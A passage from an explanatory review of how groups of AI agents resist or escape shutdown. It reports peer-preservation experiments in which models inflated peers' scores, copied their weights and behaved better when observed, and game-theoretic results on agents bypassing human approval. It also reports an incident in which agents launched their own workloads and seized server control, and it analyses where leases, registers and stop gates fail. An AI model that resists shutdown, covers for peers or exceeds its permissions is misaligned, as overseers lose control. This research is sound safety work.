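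The replication also tested a version in which the peer was a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the models did not protect the AI peer significantly more or less than the human. This is good evidence against AI systems having a special loyalty to each other, at least in grading. The comparison doesn't cover the copying of weights, since a human has none.

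Other results make it hard to predict which models will protect their peers. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did so less, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in the newer Kimi K3. In the small model OLMo-3-7B, the summed rate of all four kinds of protection fell only slightly over successive stages of training, from 16.3 to 15.1 points. But copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while behaving better under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0, so a developer who tested only for copying would have wrongly concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

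### Why would a model protect a peer?

Potter's group went on to run a series of controls in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, whose full title adds "in defiance of user instructions". The supplement describes the design of each control without giving the resulting rates. The controls bear on different explanations:

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
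| Tell the model explicitly to comply | It misunderstood what the user wanted |
| Remove a standard text that encourages independent work | The prompt pushed it to take the initiative |
| Use the names of real AI companies | It was playing along with a fiction |
| Replace the trust games with chat about weather, travel and so on | The games cued it to show loyalty |
| Run the test in software that companies use for real agents | The laboratory software produced the behaviour |
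| Use a peer from another model family | It was protecting a version of itself |
| Replace the peer's weights with a customer database | It saves any file that looks valuable |
| Make it choose between the peer's weights and a human partner's file | It protects any trusted partner |

Ambiguous instructions could explain part of the behaviour. The original file-deletion task did not forbid copying, and a careful engineer might well back up an irreplaceable file before wiping a server. In one published transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro made such a backup and reported it openly. But ambiguity does not explain well why a model would give a good grade to a peer whose accounts plainly show a loss. In the replication, 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misaligned behaviour contained reasoning that mentioned the conflict with the instructions and justified going ahead. However, another AI model assigned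 these labels, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

It is harder to rule out that the prompts pushed the models to protect their peers. Kahn describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 that traced earlier cases of blackmail and scheming against shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming fell to almost nothing, and companies rarely use it in their real prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the goal. In any case, a model set on finishing its task would have allowed the peer to be shut down.

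However, the default prompts did tell models to plan, to keep working and not to wait for permission. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini models working on Google's own code did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when a prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. The control without the standard text is therefore one of the most important. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 did protect peers in the commercial software test, but that test can't replace the control because the user had again told them to carry on without permission.

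Models may also have been playing a role. An invented company, a numerical trust score and a colleague facing deletion look rather like a test, and real company names make the scene only slightly more believable. Even in the commercial software, agents in 16 cases inspected the supposed weights and found almost all zeros, and in two of these they also found the program faking the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result. Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the cause. That is true if models play the same role at work, but a model that did so only in scenes that looked staged would be less dangerous to a real company.

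If models simply save valuable files, they should rescue a customer database at least as often as a peer's weights, because the database in the control was slightly larger and more recent, and company policy described both files as no longer needed. Across the three peer histories, models also protected cooperative peers more, even though a peer's trust score didn't change its file's value to the company. However, they might have taken a high trust score as a sign that the peer was a good product.

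Self-preservation is another possible explanation, because the peer normally had the same family name as the model. A Gemini agent that rescued "Gemini Agent 2" might have been rescuing a copy of itself. To test this, the researchers paired two Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5 with peers from rival families and with one from a made-up family.

Aversion to harm fits the comparison with humans better than any of these explanations. Safety training teaches models not to hurt people, and they may extend this to other agents. That would explain Claude Haiku 4.5's objections and why models treat human employees similarly. It doesn't by itself explain why a good history makes such a difference. That effect looks more like favouritism towards a trusted colleague.

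In the forced choice between an AI and a human, a model that saved the AI peer need not have valued AI above people, because the peer stood to lose its weights while the human stood to lose research data or personal documents. Some models avoided the choice by making room for both files. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete customer records that the company had to keep under financial rules.

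### From one peer to a group

In all these experiments, a single model decides what to do about its own shutdown or that of a peer that cannot act. None of them gave several agents the opportunity to resist together, which would require the agents to find out about the stop order, tell one another and act before the operators had finished. The experiments also provide little evidence about the newest models. Biyani and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 only on their own shutdown, and Kimi K3 is the most recent model in the peer experiments.

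The effect of peers on self-preservation is a reason to worry about groups, since every agent in a group has peers. Tests of agents working alone may therefore underestimate how often agents in a group would resist shutdown. Agents might also resist because of what they expect the others to do, even if each would accept shutdown on its own.

In the July incident, by contrast, agents recruited one another for experiments that were likely to end their runs, which suggests that keeping their peers running was not their main concern. Ending a run is also a much smaller loss than deleting a model's weights, because the model can start again. An operator who stops a group usually just ends the runs, so the experiments on copying weights may exaggerate how much agents would resist an ordinary stop order.

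Agents could still obstruct a shutdown without coordinating. Suppose the online shop with seventeen agents asks each of its four sub-agents to report which of the three agents below it are faulty and should be stopped. If each sub-agent independently has a 10% chance of covering for a faulty agent, the shop will receive at least one false report about 34% of the time. If the four are copies of one model, their choices will probably be linked, so the shop would receive false reports on fewer occasions but more of them each time. Models that cover for other models would also be a problem wherever one model monitors another.

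## If each agent accepts being switched off, will the group?

A group will not always accept being switched off, even if each agent in it would. Two agents that would each wait for human approval when working alone may both go ahead without it when working side by side. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for a simplified mathematical game. The agents in the game do not mind being switched off, have no loyalty to each other and want only what is best for the human. The group can still escape human control because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

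### One agent and an off switch

Agrawal and colleagues started from a game with one agent and one human, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game*. The agent is considering one action, such as emailing a discount code to all of a shop's customers. It has three options:

- **Act:** send the code at once, bypassing the off switch.
- **Wait:** tell the human about the plan, and let the human approve it or switch the agent off.
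- **Off:** switch itself off.

The action is worth u to the human, where u may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u. The agent wants u to be as high as possible but has only a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possible value.

Suppose the agent thinks the code has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits for a human who always decides correctly, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 6 on average. Waiting is better because the human's veto removes the bad outcomes and leaves the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the agent is. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either way.

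If the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still more than the 2 from acting. If the human is wrong more than 40% of the time, waiting is worth less than 2, so the agent does better by acting. Sometimes an agent should act without waiting for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

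A fixed error rate is the simplest way to describe a fallible human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses one to solve the game for a belief of any shape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. The human approves an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, but an action worth 0.1 only about 52% of the time. The human becomes infallible as β approaches 0, and the decision approaches a coin toss as β grows.

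Now let the agent's belief be a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ (its best guess) and standard deviation σ (its uncertainty). Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

To see why, suppose μ is positive, so that the agent is choosing between waiting and acting. The results differ only when the human says no. A refusal saves the agent from a loss if u is negative and makes it miss a gain if u is positive. Since the human refuses bad actions more often than good ones, refusals give extra weight to the left side of the bell curve. Mathematically, this shifts the whole curve left by σ²/(2β) and multiplies it by a factor that is the same for gains and losses of equal size. If μ equals the shift, the shifted curve is centred on zero, and the losses avoided exactly cancel the gains missed. The agent waits if μ is smaller than the shift and acts if it is larger.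 A negative μ gives the mirror image, in which the agent chooses between waiting and switching itself off.

With σ = β = 1, the limit is 0.5. Doubling the agent's uncertainty raises the limit to 2, while doubling β lowers it to 0.25. Designers could raise the limit by making agents very uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

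### Two agents under one human

In the multi-agent version, each of two agents controls one action and chooses to act, wait or switch off, without seeing the other's choice. If only agent 1's action goes ahead, the result is worth u₁, and if only agent 2's does, it is worth u₂. If both go ahead, the joint value depends on u₁ and u₂. The human and both agents receive the same true payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about it.

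The human decides for any agent that waits. If both wait, the human chooses among four outcomes: neither action, only agent 1's, only agent 2's, or both. The human is more likely to choose better outcomes, and β again sets the amount of error. If agent 1 has already acted, the human can only decide whether to add agent 2's action.

An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The definition for a group uses an idea from game theory, the Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, liken a Nash equilibrium to a "self-fulfilling agreement". An equilibrium can persist even when it is bad for everybody, because no player gains by changing its choice alone. Agrawal and colleagues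 call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent likes waiting at least as much as acting or switching off. They count only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random.

When values add up, so that both actions together are worth u₁ + u₂, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. The human can then decide on each action separately. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options, so it cannot change which one is best. This holds for any number of agents and a belief of any shape. In the shop, values might come close to adding up if one agent corrects spelling on the returns page while another compresses old photographs.

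But in a team, the value of one agent's action often depends on what the others do. Two discount codes that customers can combine may cost the shop more than the sum of their separate costs, and a new database may be worthless without web pages that use it. Agrawal and colleagues handle such cases with what they call the marginal contribution principle. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to act regardless, it has to consider only what its own action would add, which is the joint value minus u₂. Agent 1 then waits if and only if it would wait in the one-agent game for an action worth that much.

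Even a small interaction between two agents' actions can change whether an agent waits. Suppose both actions together are worth u₁ + u₂ + 0.15, and agent 1 believes that its own action is worth 0.4 on average, with σ = β = 1. Alone, it waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to act, its contribution rises to 0.55 and it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call the result for additive values "knife-edge". But agents well below the limit can tolerate some interaction. With a best guess of 0.2, the same bonus would raise an agent's contribution to only 0.35, and it would still wait.

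### Two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues' main example is a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. A marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, with a mean of −0.48. Again σ = β = 1. The table gives the payoff that each agent expects under its own beliefs, with agent 1's first:

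| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own, since 0.48 is below 0.5. In the table, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting when the other is off.

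If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once it does, agent 2 can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Neither then gains by going back to waiting, so both acting is an equilibrium, and it is the only pure-strategy one. By their own estimates, both agents end up worse off than if they had both waited.

The marginal contribution principle gives the same answer. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's action adds 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Under agent 1's beliefs, this has a mean of 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.32/2 = 0.16. The mean exceeds the limit, so agent 1 acts. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36, so it acts too.

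The risk for agent 1 is that the manager will mistakenly run only the other campaign. If agent 1 launches its own, at least part of the budget goes to the one it judges better. The same reasoning applies to agent 2.

The numbers were to some extent chosen to put the agents close to the limit, but the same calculation shows that it remains an equilibrium for both agents to act for any means between ±0.3 and ±0.5, all of which count as individually corrigible. The failure does depend on the manager being able to make mistakes. A manager who never erred would always pick the best available outcome, so giving them more options could never do harm, whatever the agents believed about the campaigns.

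### How much depends on the assumptions

The agents in this example choose simultaneously, and the outcome can change if one chooses first and the other sees its choice. If agent 1 goes first and acts, agent 2 will act too, leaving agent 1 with −0.10. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 does slightly better by waiting too, and agent 1 gets 0.39. So agent 1 waits, and the group stays under control. If agent 2 goes first, it knows that agent 1 will act whether agent 2 acts or waits. Agent 2 therefore does best by acting, which earns it 0.10, compared with 0.03 for waiting and 0.01 for switching off. A rule about who moves first could therefore fix the problem or leave it in place, and the designer would need to know the agents' beliefs to choose the right order.

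Agrawal and colleagues also assume the agents can't communicate. A promise to wait wouldn't help, because agent 1 would still gain by breaking it, but sharing evidence might. If the two agents compared their market research and agreed that each campaign was worth about 0 on average, neither would have a reason to act first. But more evidence also makes agents more certain, which lowers σ, and the limit shrinks with the square of σ. An agent with a mean of 0.48 that waits when σ is 1 stops waiting when σ falls to 0.9, because the limit is then 0.405. Beliefs in the game are fixed, so it can't show which effect would be stronger over months of shared work.

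Counting only pure equilibria doesn't change the result in the advertising example. Agent 2 never does best by switching off, and once that option is ruled out, agent 1 always does best by acting, so there is no equilibrium in which either agent chooses at random. The restriction matters more for some other beliefs, where Agrawal and colleagues found no pure equilibrium, which leaves open what the agents would do. Their definition also counts a group as incorrigible when an agent switches itself off without asking, which is usually a much smaller problem than acting without approval.

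It is optimistic to assume a single human who knows what every outcome is worth. If all seventeen of the shop's agents waited, the human would have to choose among 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations of actions. With several principals, such as the shop and its bank, the agents would not share a true payoff, which Agrawal and colleagues expect to make matters worse.

Language models have no explicit μ and σ, so researchers would have to test the theory through behaviour. They could give agents a decision with stated payoffs, let them ask for approval, and compare how often each agent asks when it works alone and when it works alongside others. The theory predicts that agents will ask less often when their actions interact, but not when their values add. The test would also show whether the agents care about the human's payoff at all. In the July incident, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason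 to continue, so the other agents' behaviour evidently mattered to it, but it was pursuing a score rather than protecting a human from a mistake.

If the prediction held, a team's designer could divide work so that the parts interact as little as possible, or reward agents for waiting. In the advertising example, if acting without approval reduced an agent's reward by just 0.1, each agent would wait, whatever the other did.

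### When agents know things the human does not

The advertising manager knows more than the agents. In practice an agent often knows things that its principal doesn't, and this can give even a single agent a reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an agent that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files from another agent. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

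| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. The user then learns from the request that the code is new, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the agent bypasses the user even though both want the same thing and the user reasons perfectly.

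Obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information, can make the agent wait less. This happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system when the user is told exactly which version is running. The extra knowledge makes a better joint plan possible, with an average of 4/3 instead of 1, and in that plan the agent runs one kind of code without asking. Letting the agent send short messages can also reduce waiting. But if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, waiting every time is reliably among the best plans.

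Full communication is hard to arrange in a group of language-model agents, because a sub-agent's observations reach the principal through an orchestrator's summary. That summary is a limited channel, which gives no guarantee. To apply the result, the designer would have to attach the relevant evidence to each request for approval and make sure that no agent shortened it along the way. The principal would also need time to read it. Garber and colleagues assume that asking takes no time or effort and happens only once, which is far from true when many agents ask all day.

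Conflicting interests cause a different problem. Dable-Heath and colleagues studied two agents that can each take one of two actions or ask a human to choose. They call the system corrigible only if the sole equilibrium is for both agents to ask. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing and how often the human decides rationally. When neither agent's best action depends on the other's, agents ask more readily if they expect good decisions, as intuition suggests. But when one of the possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best move depends entirely on the other's, an agent with certain beliefs asks less as the human becomes more rational.

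This is consistent with the finding that an infallible manager would solve the advertising problem, because the advertising agents share one true payoff and a good decision helps both. In the rock-paper-scissors case, the agents' payoffs conflict, so a human who decides well for one agent may hurt the other.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied a defender and an attacker on a computer network, where only the defender has to be corrigible. If the defender is at all unsure of the payoffs and believes that the human is fully rational and on its side, it has a reason to ask the human. If the human decides by coin toss, the defender never has more reason to ask than to act alone.

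With these results, a designer could in principle map the beliefs under which agents ask and keep them within that region. For language models, the designer would have to find out which situations the agents treat as conflicts and how much they trust their supervisor. With more agents and actions, the computation needed grows quickly, and Dable-Heath and colleagues expect agents to ask less often. They leave open whether agents that keep learning would drift out of the safe region, so the designer would have to check the map again after every round of training.

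### Agents with goals of their own

All of these games start from agents that want what the human wants. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers a capable agent that simply has a goal, and proves three theorems about a shutdown button the agent can influence. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discerning enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

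The step from usefulness to caring about the button is the least obvious. Suppose an agent discovers facts and always prefers more of them in a run of a given length. It might discover between 0 and 5 facts before an early shutdown, or between 0 and 5 in a longer run, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 facts to that same short run, because it prefers 5 facts to 4. Each short run can therefore be as good as at most one long run. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the remaining pairs, at least 30, it has a reason to care whether somebody presses the button.

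The argument assumes that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley suggests exploring agents without this property, which would have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a group, an agent with no preference about when it is switched off could still prefer that another agent keep running, and the peer-preservation experiments suggest that this is a real possibility. Developers would have to train language models to have no preference about how long any agent in the group runs, and then test whether this holds when the other agents' work affects the task.

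### Ranking deference above the task

A more direct approach is to make waiting for approval a goal that outranks the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

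Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success on lower-ranked objectives can't make up for failing to wait. Suppose the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, truthfulness is scored from −1 to 1, caution from −1 to 0, and the task from −10 to 10. If an agent acts without approval, its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1, which lowers its total by 200 points. It could regain at most 120 points from truthfulness, 50 from caution and 20 from the task, or 190 in total.

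This removes the cause of the advertising failure. The reward for waiting depends only on the agent's own choice, so an agent built exactly this way would wait regardless of what it believed about the others. That inference goes a little beyond Nayebi's proofs, which cover one agent and the agents it creates. It also requires the limits on the task score to hold for joint outcomes.

The drawback is that the agent asks the human about every action. If each of the shop's seventeen agents took 100 actions, the shop would face 1,700 requests. Nayebi's guarantee that the human benefits overall also assumes that the human always stops an action that looks harmful on balance, which seems unlikely after a thousand requests.

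The part of the proposal most relevant to groups concerns agents that create other agents. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many steps requires every sub-agent to shut down on request, leave the switch alone and pass the same requirements on to any agents it creates. To ensure this, he stipulates that each new agent inherits all five objectives word for word. This is a design rule, and the theorem does not show that agents would follow it by themselves. An orchestrator that starts copies of its own model might satisfy the rule if the objectives were part of the model's training, but it would not if it used an agent from another company or if the objectives existed only in a prompt that it could rewrite.

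Nayebi also derives a bound on the probability of failure when agents learn the objectives imperfectly, but the bound is weak over many steps. It applies only if every safety margin is larger than 2Rγ/(1 − γ), where R is the most the agent can score in one step and γ is how much it values the next step compared with the present one. One of the margins is always less than a quarter of R, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent barely looks ahead. Even at γ = 0.1, the bound grows about tenfold with each further step, so it soon rules nothing out. This weakness in the guarantee is not evidence that ranked objectives fail in practice.

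There is also no general way to check whether a sub-agent has stayed corrigible after an attacker has altered it. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which no computer program can do. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so an operator could certify an agent for a short job and check it again before the next.

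Nayebi suggests building the objectives into a language model using signals such as the probability that the model produces a stop marker, its score on tests of factual accuracy, and how much an action changes its internal state. He says the signals for honesty and caution work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours with tools would need much richer training data. Some transcripts from the July incident ran to millions of tokens.

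### Training models to ask when it matters

An agent that always asks is safe but slow, so ideally agents would learn which steps need approval. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained language models to do this. At each step, the agent either goes ahead or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts it or checks. The human can correct or stop the agent only if the agent asks and the human checks. Both receive the same reward, which falls sharply after an unsafe action and slightly whenever the agent asks or the human checks.

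In a small grid world with patches of lava that the agent had never been trained to avoid, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. Asking and checking fell from about half of all steps to 28%. Overman and Bayati then used 144 office and household scenarios. In one, a user says "Place my first trade on Binance" without saying what to buy or how much. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model played the agent and the human, and learned to ask and check mainly at the risky points.

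The agent and the human share a reward, so almost by definition, anything that benefits the agent also benefits the human. But the rules also allow a bad equilibrium in which the agent never asks and the human never checks. Neither gains by changing alone, however much damage the agent does, because asking and checking are each wasted effort without the other. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement exists, and their models reached one. They also prove that learning settles into an equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium will be safe.

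Adding agents would create more ways for this to go wrong, since every agent would have to learn when to ask while the human learned which agents to check. Training on one shared reward could at least narrow the differences in belief that caused the advertising failure. But someone would first have to specify which joint actions are unsafe. Overman and Bayati's scenarios had only 7 to 10 states each, with a set probability and severity of harm at every risky step. Three actions that each looked harmless exposed the shop's customer records, and a reward that scored them one at a time would not have reflected the danger.

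## How can a whole group of agents be stopped?

Stopping a group of agents takes more than ending the programs they run in. In a coordinated shutdown, the operator finds every agent, prevents new ones from starting, withdraws the group's permissions and computing resources, deals with half-finished actions, confirms that everything has stopped, and decides who may restart it. Ideally, none of these steps depends on the agents' incentives to wait for approval, since those incentives can fail in a group.

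No published trial seems to have timed the shutdown of a whole live group of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's record of July 2026 and from tests of the stop controls in software for building agents. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to tell whether many machines working together have finished, and several of their methods apply to groups of AI agents.

### Finding the agents and preventing new ones

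An operator that shuts agents down one by one can stop only those it knows about. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a register that gives each agent a unique identifier and records its owner, the tools it may use and whether it may create sub-agents. With such a register, the online shop could list all seventeen of its agents without relying on the orchestrator.

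A register doesn't include anything that agents start by other routes. In July, OpenAI had to end six workloads that agents had launched for themselves on its systems. On 29 July, after reporting a complete shutdown, it found a version of the research model that was easy to overlook because it handled little traffic.

The order of the steps also matters, and it is safer to block new agents from starting before ending any. Orchestrators often replace a worker that disappears, because programs crash frequently. If the shop ended the twelve agents at the bottom first, the four sub-agents might start twelve more. If it ended the orchestrator first, the other sixteen might keep running. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs already under way and then, on 20 July, changed its systems so that the test could not run. Five days later it halted all training and use of the research model and of models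 derived from it.

### Permissions that run out

Withdrawing permissions can stop even an agent that nobody has found, as long as the systems it acts on check its permissions every time it acts. But the agent may have spread its permissions by passing a password to a sub-agent or using it to create a new account, and cancelling the original password leaves the new account working.

A lease avoids some of this, because it is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. If a computer crashed while it held a lease on a file, the server only had to wait for the lease to run out before letting others change the file. Leases could help with shutdown because an agent that never receives a renewal loses its permission, whereas one that never receives a stop order keeps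 running.

*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for connecting agents across machines, reports a small test in which software registered routes to a service with five-second leases and checked every half second whether others could still look them up. Routes it renewed every two seconds were there in all 240 checks. Routes it stopped renewing were gone by the first check after the lease expired, between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration. The test covered only the lookup, so it shows that leases can keep new requests from reaching an agent, but not that they interrupt an agent already at work.

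Leases can also be shorter for riskier permissions. In one setting in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent may hold an extra read permission for up to 60 minutes but an extra write permission for only 20. The system that issued the permission revokes it when it expires, whether or not the agent cooperates. If only the agent checked the expiry time, the limit would be no safer than an instruction in its prompt.

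### A 30-second lease on seventeen agents

Suppose each of the shop's agents needs a lease that lasts 30 seconds from its latest renewal, and each parent renews the leases of the agents directly below it. The shop decides to stop the group just after renewing the orchestrator's lease, so the orchestrator keeps its permissions for another 30 seconds. Just before they lapse, it renews the leases of its four sub-agents until second 60. Just before second 60, the sub-agents renew the leases of the twelve agents at the bottom until second 90.

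If a central service renews all seventeen leases instead, the shop tells the service to stop renewing, and every lease runs out within 30 seconds:

| Who renews the leases | Orchestrator stops within | Sub-agents stop within | Bottom agents stop within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Each parent, but no lease may outlast the parent's | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
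| A central service | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

In the middle row, a delegated permission may expire earlier than the parent's but never later, a rule from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). This removes the delay without a central service, but it leaves little time for late renewals. If every parent renews every 10 seconds, the orchestrator always has at least 20 seconds left on its lease, while just before renewal a sub-agent may have only 10 and a bottom agent none. A single late message could then stop a healthy agent, and a fourth level of agents would need longer leases or more frequent renewals.

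Relying on a central service makes the group less reliable. If the service fails for longer than the time left on the leases, all seventeen agents stop, even though they are working properly. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. Many five-second interruptions might never stop the group, but a single 43-minute outage certainly would. Five-minute leases would keep the agents running through more interruptions, but would also let them run for up to five minutes after the shop wanted them to stop. The service is a single point of failure, as was the lone file server in *Leases*. Renewal by parents also has a single point of failure, because a crash of the orchestrator eventually stops every agent below it.

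The shop could run three copies of the service and require two of them to agree on each renewal, so that renewals continue if one fails. This protects better against crashes than against intruders, who could use the same flaw to take over all three. An intruder in control of the service could keep a dangerous group running or stop a healthy one. Gray and Cheriton claim correct behaviour only for non-Byzantine failures, in which parts may crash or lose messages but do not mislead one another. OpenAI's agents repeatedly gained administrator control of a server they were only supposed to use, so a lease service would have to run where the agents cannot take control of it.

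A smaller problem is that *Leases* relies on the machines' clocks agreeing closely. The payment system will honour a 30-second lease for 35 seconds if its clock is five seconds behind.

Cutting off computing resources is a cruder method that doesn't depend on permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions Sentry, a design from the chipmaker NVIDIA that watches agents from outside the machine they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to leave its boundary. Such a monitor could stay in control even if agents took over the machine, but it would also cut them off mid-task.

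### Actions already under way

Agents can finish an action after the operator has apparently stopped them. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, reject, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The main tests used small scripted programs instead of AI models, so the results reflect how the frameworks behave rather than any model's willingness to stop.

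In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Whether it did depended on how the tool ran, which an operator would hardly notice. Several Python frameworks cancelled one kind of tool cleanly but let a tool on a separate thread finish.

Pausing for approval was no more reliable. Five of the frameworks can pause before a sensitive action, but in all five, another action started in the same step had already happened by the time a person said no. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. The pause held back all 331 unrelated actions scheduled for later steps, but none of the 577 actions that shared its step.

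It is less clear how often this would matter in practice. Models connected to unmodified frameworks took such an early action in 215 of 1,200 runs, on tasks written to make it possible. On more natural tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. In a large group, however, many agents may be partway through a step when the stop order arrives, and each may complete at least one more action.

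Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if agents cannot bypass it, and agents in the July incident were good at finding workarounds.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compared three ways of stopping an action that an agent had already scheduled. When they only cancelled the action, it still took effect in both trials. In the next trial they also withdrew the permission at its source, but the action took effect again because the change had not reached the receiving system. When they also installed a block at the receiving system, it rejected the action in both trials. They ran these few trials on one local test system, so the results show how cancellation and withdrawal can fail,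 but not how often they fail in real cloud services.

The shop should send the stop order to its database, payment system and email service as well as to its agents. But blocking every action at once can also do damage. If the block comes after an agent has charged a customer but before it has recorded the order, the customer has paid but won't receive the goods. If the block interrupts a database conversion, neither the old software nor the new may be able to read the database.

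The shop therefore has to decide in advance which actions to finish, which to undo and which to freeze. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, and Zhu and Wang treat repairs as a separate job with its own authorisation. That is sensible, because the blocks that stopped the group would also stop a repair that used the group's old permissions. The person or other agent making the repair needs new permissions limited to that job.

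### Confirming that everything has stopped

Asking each agent in turn whether it has finished doesn't show that the whole group has finished, because an agent can receive new work after it answers. Suppose the shop asks its test sub-agent at noon, and it replies that it is idle. Three seconds later, the database sub-agent sends the test sub-agent a new job and goes idle. Two seconds after that, the shop asks the database sub-agent, which also replies that it is idle. Both answers were true when given, but the test sub-agent is now working on the new job.

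Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, showed how to detect when a group of computers that hand subtasks to one another has finished. Every message that hands over work must eventually get one signal in return. A computer can answer most messages at any time, but it answers the message that first set it to work only when it has nothing left to do and has received a signal for everything it handed on.

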